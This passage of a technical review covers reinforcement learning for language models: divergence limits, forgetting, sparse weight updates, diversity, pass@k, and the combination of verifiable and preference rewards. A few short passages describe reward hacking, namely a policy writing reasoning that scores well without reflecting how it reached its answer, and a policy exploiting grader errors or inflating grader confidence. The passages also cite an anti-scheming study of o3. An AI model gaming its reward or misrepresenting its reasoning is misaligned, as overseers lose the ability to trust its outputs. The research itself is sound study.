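- the update would move the policy further from the sampler

The method always allows updates that bring the two closer together. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the change as replacing a relative limit with an absolute one. The absolute change in the sampled token's probability is only a lower bound on the total variation, but a more detailed version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

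Qi and colleagues tested stability with 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable training method should eventually get it to solve all of them. Methods that didn't limit how much the model could change collapsed even at a very low learning rate, while the model trained with DPPO solved close to 100% of the problems.

The limit also has to use the probabilities that the sampler had when it generated the response. Many systems instead recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measure change from those. When the researchers altered DPPO to do this, training collapsed. Skipping the recomputation also cuts training compute by about 25%.

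A very small share of updates caused the damage. The researchers stabilised an unstable method by blocking only the updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. Training remained unstable when they raised the threshold to 0.8. They suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely can damage what it knows.

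*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives further evidence that distance from the sampler matters. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, GRPO used a KL penalty measured from the sampler instead of from a reference model. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

GLM-5 uses IcePop to deal with differences between the training software and the generating software. For each token, it divides the training software's probability by the generating software's, using the same weights for both. If the result is between 0.5 and 2, it multiplies the token's update by that number. Otherwise it ignores the token. For example, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 give a factor of 1.2, while 0.30 and 0.12 give 2.5, so the second token is ignored. A separate PPO-style limit handles changes in the weights. For long agent tasks, GLM-5 instead compares the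 current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during generation, which covers both kinds of difference. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 similarly ignores tokens whose log ratio is outside a set interval.

These masks are useful with either source of reward. Ivison and colleagues adopted DPPO because it seemed to limit collapse in their terminal tasks. Qi and colleagues also trained two models with a learned reward model, and DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level. One of the models won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

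But even with a mask, a developer using a reward model still needs some limit on total drift, such as a KL penalty with a fixed reference model or a short run. The sampler gets new weights throughout training, so the policy can stay close to it at every step and still end up very far from the original model. A faster rise in a learned score can also bring over-optimisation sooner. Even without a penalty, the reference model can be useful for monitoring, and T1 keeps a frozen copy just to measure the divergence.

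## What changes in the model as it drifts

The KL divergence measures how far a policy's responses have moved, but not whether the model has lost old abilities, become repetitive or started to reason in ways that people can't follow. Researchers study these changes separately, usually by comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, or a trained model with its starting point, so there is little direct evidence on how the effects of human-feedback and rule-based rewards differ.

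### Forgetting

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task. The SFT models improved similarly but lost much more of their earlier abilities, especially when trained on mathematics.

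The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π is the policy, measured on prompts from the new task. This reverses the order in the usual penalty, so it averages over the original model's responses instead of the policy's. For the language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The paper's often-cited R² of 0.96 comes from a small image-recognition network.

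A network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counts as correct for an image of a 4. Suppose the network initially gives the labels 4, 6 and 9 probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% for that image. Dropping the 9 and rescaling the rest gives 83% and 17%. The divergence of these new probabilities from the initial ones, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, the lowest possible for a network that is always right. SFT on data that labels the image 6 would also make the network always right, but with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

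Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the correct policy closest to the starting point. SFT can cause even less forgetting if its examples are chosen well. The small network forgot less when the researchers trained it with SFT on the closest correct labels than when they used reinforcement learning.

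Another experiment tested whether GRPO forgets less than SFT because it uses on-policy data or because it learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct responses forgot roughly as little as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, learned from good and bad responses written by other models, and forgot roughly as much as SFT. The on-policy data therefore seem to explain the difference.

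In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The table shows the losses for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
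|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

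Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed the results, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT caused little or no forgetting even without fully on-policy data, as long as the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch. Responses generated only once, by the initial model, were not enough. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from what the policy already did.

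Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, using SFT on either its own responses or a larger model's. Training on the larger model's responses moved it further (a divergence of 48.4 compared with 39.3) but caused less forgetting (a loss of 28.9 points compared with 34.6). A large divergence is therefore a useful warning of forgetting but doesn't determine how much occurs.

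These results don't favour RLVR over RLHF, because both normally train on the policy's own responses and the two papers tested reinforcement learning only with verifiable rewards. InstructGPT got worse at some public language benchmarks during RLHF, so on-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. Lambert reports that Ouyang and colleagues corrected this by adding next-token prediction on pretraining text to the objective. DPO on a fixed dataset may offer less protection against forgetting than on-policy RLHF, given how SimPO performed in the chemistry experiment.

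### Drift and benchmark scores in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 project trained a model on GSM8K with values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001 to measure how drift during RLVR affects performance on tasks outside the training data. *Tülu 3* reports that a lower β let the policy drift further and usually lowered its average score across all benchmarks, though in one set of runs the policy that drifted furthest had the highest average. More drift didn't reliably increase the training reward in mathematics.

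RLVR improved the final 8-billion-parameter model on the tasks it trained on and made it slightly worse elsewhere. Its GSM8K score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its safety score fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. Its overall average rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some other runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests.

Of the two checkpoints described earlier, the weaker one drifted further to reach the same reward. It had only been through SFT, while the stronger one had also been through DPO. The extra drift fits the log(1/p) limit from the previous section. If the SFT model solved 70% of the problems and the DPO model 80%, they would need to diverge by at least 0.36 and 0.22 nats, respectively, to reach perfect accuracy. But each run measured drift from its own starting point, so the DPO model's measured drift doesn't include how far DPO had already moved it.

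The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward. The verifiable reward alone gave better GSM8K results, and the added scores made the benchmark averages noisier. The experiment doesn't show how far the reward model alone would have moved the policy.

### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behaviour while appearing to leave most of its weights alone. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. The share was similar with a verifiable reward (86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) and with preference data (81.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO).

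Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Just above 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value unchanged. Training systems keep a more precise copy in which small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five kinds of reinforcement learning run. More than 99.4% of the precise values changed, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 values changed between one synchronisation and the next.

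When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity in the weight updates disappeared and the model performed just as well. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to stay stable, so more of its weight changes are so small that rounding erases them.

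The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how researchers define a change. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change and found that 77% of the weights in the model DeepScaleR were unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that accounts for each weight's size, because bfloat16 is more precise for small numbers, and found only 54% unchanged in the same model.

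Zhu and colleagues also found that SFT substantially rotated the directions in a weight matrix that most strongly affect its output, while RLVR left them almost unchanged. In their comparison, five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance.

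To test whether the starting model causes this overlap, researchers rearranged the weights in some layers without changing the model's output. The overlap in those layers fell to chance level, so the structure of the starting model strongly influences where RLVR changes the weights.

Two models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO showed the same pattern as the RLVR models, which suggests that preference training and RLVR change the weights in similar ways. But the preference-trained models started from Llama 3, while most of the RLVR models started from Qwen, and DPO and SimPO don't use a separate reward model. A direct comparison would train the same starting model on the same prompts, once with a human-feedback reward and once with a rule-based reward.

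Training may also be able to work by changing weights other than the ones it normally changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of the weights and matched or beat full RLVR with three models on two kinds of task. All the different random selections worked, even though they hardly overlapped.

Separately trained models can be hard to combine even when training changed few of their weights. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and tested the merged models on GSM8K. With every standard merging method, merging two RLVR models gave a lower score than the pair's average, while merging two SFT models gave a higher one. The RLVR models' weight changes were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.

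This is compatible with the overlap Zhu and colleagues found. Two runs can change the same weights in orthogonal directions, for example if one raises two weights equally and the other raises the first but lowers the second by the same amount. Wu and colleagues developed a merging method that worked better for RLVR models by keeping the weights most important to each task where the changes conflict. The comparison with SFT used only a few published models, so differences in their training data may also have affected the result.

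The size of the weight changes predicts forgetting poorly. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image-recognition experiment, three measures of weight change had R² values of 0.34 to 0.58 for predicting forgetting, compared with 0.96 for the KL divergence.

### Variety of responses

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses more alike. Kirk and colleagues documented this for RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). On summarisation and instruction following, RLHF models did better than SFT models on unfamiliar prompts, but their responses to the same prompt varied much less.

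Studies of RLVR often measure variety by entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model might write next, where p is a token's probability. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the prevailing view that RLVR sharply lowers entropy, which improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces success over many attempts.

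*UpSkill* (2026) illustrates this with yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is yes 70% of the time. SFT would teach a model that can't tell the questions apart to answer yes 70% of the time, while GRPO would teach it to always answer yes, because that is right most often. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Policy | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in two attempts |
|---|---|---|
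| Yes 70% of the time | 58% | 79% |
| Always yes | 70% | 70% |

The policy can also lose variety when many responses are correct, but the reason depends on the reward. A reward model usually gives two good responses different scores and so pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring one. A pass-or-fail check gives them the same score, so the reward neither encourages variety nor prevents its loss. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong responses removed, which preserves the variety among the correct ones. But if β is exactly zero, a policy that always gives the same correct response is also optimal.

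Training can still favour one correct method by chance. If five responses in a group solve a problem with algebra and one solves it with a diagram, all six get the same reward, but the update reinforces algebra five times. The policy then uses diagrams less often in the next batch.

The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this loss of variety. If the policy drops one of two methods that the reference model uses equally often, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only 0.69 nats. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), grows without limit as that method disappears, because it averages over everything the reference model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes using this reversed form to preserve variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses an adjustable setting to move gradually between the two forms and tests the results on Lean proofs. The setting controls a trade-off between getting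 more individual attempts right and solving more problems over many attempts.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) offers a rare comparison of the two types of reward, apparently on the same starting model. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and used Self-BLEU to measure how much they overlapped, with a lower score meaning more variety. The model trained with a rule-based reward scored 24.0, the one trained with a reward model scored 23.9, and an instruction-tuned model scored 23.7. Neither reward seems to have reduced variety much. However, Self-BLEU counts shared words and phrases, so it can miss repetition when responses express the same idea in different words. The rules checked content and style against reference answers, so the result may not apply to a pass-or-fail check in mathematics.

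### New abilities or better use of old ones

Falling variety is also part of a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. Researchers study this question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training can raise pass@k when k is small and lower it when k is large, as in this example with two problems.

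| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter starting model than for its trained version. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

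The starting model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new ways to reason. The gains from random rewards described earlier fit this explanation.

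The pattern held for six reinforcement learning algorithms. Generating 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than training without the penalty, so in this case penalising drift did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Lower entropy was only part of the cause, because the trained model's pass@k was still lower than the starting model's when Yue and colleagues sampled it more randomly to match the starting model's entropy.

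*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after longer training on a wider range of tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe a run of more than 3,000 steps that included mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. *ProRL* reports that the trained model outperformed its starting model even at large k, including on tasks where the starting model failed every attempt.

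When a model gets many attempts at each problem (a large k), lucky guesses can look like ability. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution to five of the six AIME problems they could judge, so guessing doesn't explain most of these successes. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test.

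A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem before training could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. What looks like a new ability after training might therefore be a rare solution that training made common. That would still be a major practical improvement, because 256 attempts are useful only if a checker can pick out the correct one. The two studies also used different starting models and tasks, so training length may not be the only reason their results differ.

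*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RLVR may fail to extend a model's range because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its responses are wrong. The paper argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can help the model go beyond its original limits.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training can get stuck on a method that is only sometimes right if the starting model is poor. In its example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more numbers. Writing two 1s always passes, while writing two 2s passes only if the prompt is 1. Because writing two 2s is rewarded half the time, a poor starting model can settle on it and never learn to write two 1s.

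By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that RLVR often makes existing abilities more reliable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises recent studies this way, and cites others that stress the importance of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Researchers still disagree mainly about whether longer training, a better curriculum or more varied tasks can add new abilities. The study by Yue and colleagues and *ProRL* used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit for the largest models. Neither compared RLVR with RLHF.

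### Readability of the reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether people can read the reasoning before it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance.

One possible reason the language reward lowers performance is that GRPO can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct, but 15 are entirely in English and one is 10% Chinese. Their rewards then differ only in the language reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the mixed response an advantage of −3.87, so the update strongly discourages a correct solution.

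Strange reasoning has also appeared in later models. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used ordinary words in unusual ways that were hard to interpret. The paper did not test whether outcome-only rewards caused this.

A reward model doesn't necessarily make reasoning more readable, because some reward models, such as DeepSeek's helpfulness model, don't score the reasoning. One that does could encourage clearer writing, but the policy might also learn to write reasoning that scores well without reflecting how it reached the answer.

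## Using both kinds of reward in one model

Neither kind of reward covers everything a general-purpose model has to do, so developers often use both. They can apply the two rewards one after the other, choose a reward for each prompt, or train separate models with different rewards and combine the models. Some newer rewards fall between the two kinds and use a language model to check responses against explicit criteria.

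### What each stage added to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tested R1 at several points in its training. The first round of SFT, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, produced Dev1. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards turned it into Dev2, and a second round of SFT, on both reasoning and general data, produced Dev3. The last stage of reinforcement learning used both kinds of reward and produced R1. The table gives some of the results Guo and colleagues report.

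| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, rule-based rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points. AlpacaEval rose by less than 6 points and Arena-Hard fell by almost 4. The final stage produced large gains on general requests and little change on AIME.

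The table can't show how much of the final improvement came from the preference reward, because training introduced both preference rewards and general prompts in the last 400 steps, and practice on a wider range of requests may also have helped. Test scores from just before those steps would have shown what the earlier rule-based training contributed. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the final stage, compared with 153 in the first round of reinforcement learning. A reward for helpful answers to general questions is unlikely to have caused that gain, so the longer period of rule-based training probably did.

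DeepSeek combined the rewards by choosing which kind to use for each prompt. For mathematics problems, it checked the answer. For general requests, it added a format reward to a score from either the helpfulness model or the safety model, depending on which dataset the request came from. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so preference scores were never compared directly with correctness scores, although both kinds of reward changed the same weights.

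### Separate stages and summed rewards in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 keeps the two sources further apart. After SFT, it trains on preference pairs with DPO and then on verifiable rewards alone. The table shows the changes in its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
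| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO added 19 points on AlpacaEval but lowered the MATH score by 3.5. RLVR then raised MATH above its pre-DPO score without lowering the AlpacaEval score. The two stages also differ in algorithm and prompts, but the pattern agrees with DeepSeek's. The benefit of RLVR varied with model size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the overall average only from 75.9 to 76.0 and left GSM8K unchanged at 93.5. The policy changed little during that run, with a KL divergence below 1, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate.

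Lambert and colleagues also tested adding the two rewards together for the same response. They trained a DPO checkpoint with PPO for about 13 passes over the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. One set of runs rewarded only correct answers, and the other added a reward model's score. Each set used six values of β from 0.1 to 0.001. The correctness reward alone worked better, but the size of the difference is uncertain because they plotted the results without giving exact scores.

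A likely reason is that the reward model scored equally correct responses differently. Suppose two responses both get the 10 points for a right answer, and the reward model gives them 2 and −1. The totals are 12 and 9, so training favours the first, though the difference may have nothing to do with arithmetic. This happens more often as the policy learns to solve more problems. DeepSeek avoided the issue by not using preference scores on mathematics.

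A reward model can also help with verifiable rewards by serving as the starting point for PPO's critic. Lambert and colleagues found that the critic worked better when it started as a reward model than when it started as the DPO model. Training the reward model took fairly little compute, at 72 GPU-hours for the final 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 520 for the reinforcement learning.

### From written rules to extracted rules

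OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety, described in the first section, were an early attempt to make part of a preference reward explicit by writing it as yes-or-no propositions for a language model to check. For the earlier Sparrow, DeepMind instead had people label violations of rules that researchers had written, then trained a separate reward model on those labels. Using this model alongside a preference reward reduced the number of violations.

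This approach suits safety because a company usually has a written policy to start from. For general requests, somebody has to work out the rules. Wang and Xiong point out that this takes expertise and often has to be repeated for each new setting. AutoRule, their method described earlier, instead uses DeepSeek-R1 to extract rules from preference data, in this case 256 pairs from UltraFeedback. Merging duplicates leaves only 1–2% of the original rules. One of those left is that the model should ask for clarification when a request lacks context.

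During training, the rule-based part of the reward is

10 × (share of rules met) − 7.5

so a response that meets 75% of the rules gets 0 and one that meets them all gets 2.5. Wang and Xiong chose this scale to match the scores of the ordinary reward model that supplies the rest of the reward, since otherwise one part could swamp the other.

A Llama 3 8B policy trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The same training without the rules gave 15.1%, and careful tuning to control length gave 16.8%. But the Llama model that judged the rules was also instructed to pass a response only if it was concise. Removing that instruction lowered the win rate to 16.5%, and removing the rescaling as well lowered it to 14.5%. Most of the gain seems to depend on the conciseness instruction, and the extracted rules alone did no better than the baselines.

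AutoRule also depends on three models, since R1 writes the rules, Llama applies them, and the reward model supplies the rest of the score. The policy can learn to exploit mistakes made by any of the three.

### Yes-or-no principles from human comments

A comparison shows which response a person preferred but not why. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia project, used written comments to recover the reasons. Its source dataset has about 40,000 prompts, each with two responses and comments from up to three people. DeepSeek-V3 turned the comments into principles with yes-or-no answers. For example, if a reviewer wrote that some code fixed the problem but lacked inline comments, the data would record "includes inline comments: no".

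Most of the work went into removing unreliable labels. V3 had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the researchers discarded quotations that didn't match the original comment. They also dropped principles that a response only partly met. Finally, they kept a principle only if all the annotators had mentioned something similar, as measured by a text-embedding model. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched across annotators. When three people checked a sample of 126, a majority agreed with the extracted principle and its answer 88.9% of the time.

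The resulting reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and scores the response as

r = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The reward is 2.2 when the probability of "yes" is 90% and 4.6 when it is 99%. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, this reward has no upper limit, although the labels have only two values. A policy can therefore keep raising its score by making the grader more confident, even after the response clearly meets the principle.

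The table compares a fast version of this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses.

| Test | Bradley–Terry model | Yes-or-no principles |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 89.2 | 85.5 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 68.9 | 76.3 |

The gain came from the hard pairs, while accuracy on the easy ones fell slightly. At test time, the researchers gave the model a principle suited to each category of question. When they always used "accuracy of information", its overall scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. Much of the advantage on JudgeBench therefore depended on matching the principle to the category.

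Wang and colleagues also trained a slower version that reasons before it answers, and used it as the reward for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when it trained with the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't reason first, so the principles may explain only part of the difference. The reasoning version took more than 10 seconds per response, while the fast version took less than 0.1. It was also less accurate on a test of principles such as clarity and repetition, scoring 83.8% compared with the fast version's 91.6%.

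Each training prompt has its own principle, which isn't included in the policy's input. If the principle is clarity, a clear response with a factual error can still earn a high reward. The method relies on other prompts to penalise such errors.

### Rubrics and checklists for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. Suppose a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. A judge without a rubric may prefer a long, informed answer about armed conflict that never mentions thumb wars. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one judge preferred the wrong answer to this question and another reached no decision. Their system first wrote a rubric with two hard rules, that the response must address thumb wars and consider both kinds of violence. Its judge then chose the right answer.

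The researchers alternated between training the rubric writer and the judge, which are separate 8-billion-parameter models. Each earns a reward when the judge's verdict matches a preference label, so the rubrics depend indirectly on the same data as an ordinary reward model. Average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4% when the researchers trained the rubric writer before the judge.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with DPO on preference pairs from different sources of feedback. IFEval uses programs to check whether a response follows the instructions in the prompt. The chat column averages results from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use language models as judges.

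| Source of feedback | IFEval | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| General language-model judge | 75.2 | 39.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| RLCF, an earlier checklist method | 78.6 | 44.1 |
| Rubric writer and judge | 80.4 | 51.7 |

The Skywork reward model improved chat but made the policy slightly worse at following precise instructions. The methods with explicit criteria improved both. Many of the baseline scores come from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect the training set-up. In online training with GRPO, the rubrics raised the average over several benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for a reasoning reward model without this training.

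For GRPO, the policy generates a baseline response by always choosing the most likely token. The judge compares each of the other responses with this baseline twice, once in each order, and the reward is the fraction of the two comparisons the response wins. A reward of 0.5 usually means the judge's verdict changed with the order, so the reward partly filters out the judge's order bias.

Rubrics still leave the final decision to a language model. On RewardBench 2's precise-instruction tests, the rubric system was right only 41.9% of the time. A developer can use a program to check a requirement such as a word limit and leave the other criteria to the model.

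*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops separate scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek writes rubrics and has the policy itself grade the responses. Reinforcement learning trains the model's grading along with its other abilities, which keeps the grader from falling behind the policy. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

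When a model grades its own responses, a blind spot can affect both the responses and the grades. In the grading experiments described earlier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that graded its own responses became worse than it was before training. That model had not been trained as a grader and was far smaller than DeepSeek-V4, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4 would also get worse.

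### Reasoning under a preference reward

RLVR made it common for models to reason at length before answering, but such reasoning doesn't require a verifiable reward. In the paired comparison described in the first section, Bhaskar and colleagues used about 7,500 real user prompts and a reward model that scored only the final response. After GRPO, the reasoning model did better at chat in all six pairs. The table shows its lead, in points, before and after reinforcement learning.

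| Starting point | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with SFT | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with SFT | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with SFT | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without SFT | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B without SFT | −1.0 | 5.5 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a preference reward can teach useful reasoning, since reasoning gave no advantage there before reinforcement learning. In the first two rows, reasoning already had the lead after SFT, and reinforcement learning narrowed it.

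Reasoning didn't help with everything. Among the models that started from Qwen2.5 7B with SFT, the one that reasoned scored 67.3 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.8 for the one that answered directly. Reasoning also makes each rollout longer, so adding it to preference training increases the compute needed for generation, which is low for ordinary chat.

### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

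Training one model on several tasks can improve one ability at the expense of another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* calls this the see-saw effect. To address it, Xiaomi trained separate specialists from a common SFT model and then transferred their abilities to a single student.

Each specialist can be trained with a reward that suits its task. Xiaomi used both programs and a language-model judge to score mathematics, code and logic. Coding agents had to pass unit tests, and a vision model graded web pages from video recordings of the pages in use. For helpfulness and safety, a language model graded responses using detailed rubrics with reference answers.

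In the last stage, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the system sends it to the specialist for that type of prompt. The specialist doesn't write anything. It only processes the student's text to find the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

where π is the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist 0.4, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gave it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39.

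On average, this minimises KL(π ‖ π_teacher), the same divergence as in the usual KL penalty but measured from the specialist teacher instead of the reference model. The student therefore drifts towards a chosen target. With this term alone, the best possible student would match each specialist on that specialist's prompts. By default, Xiaomi also adds an advantage based on an outcome reward such as correctness, which allows the student to do better than the specialists.

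The table shows the student's scores before and after distillation. In the rows marked "itself", no specialist did better than the original student.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
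| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student slightly surpassed its teachers in mathematics and programming, but it closed only about a third of the gap in web research. Its largest drop from its starting level was in creative writing, which has no answer key. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong. Distillation reduced the see-saw effect but did not eliminate it.

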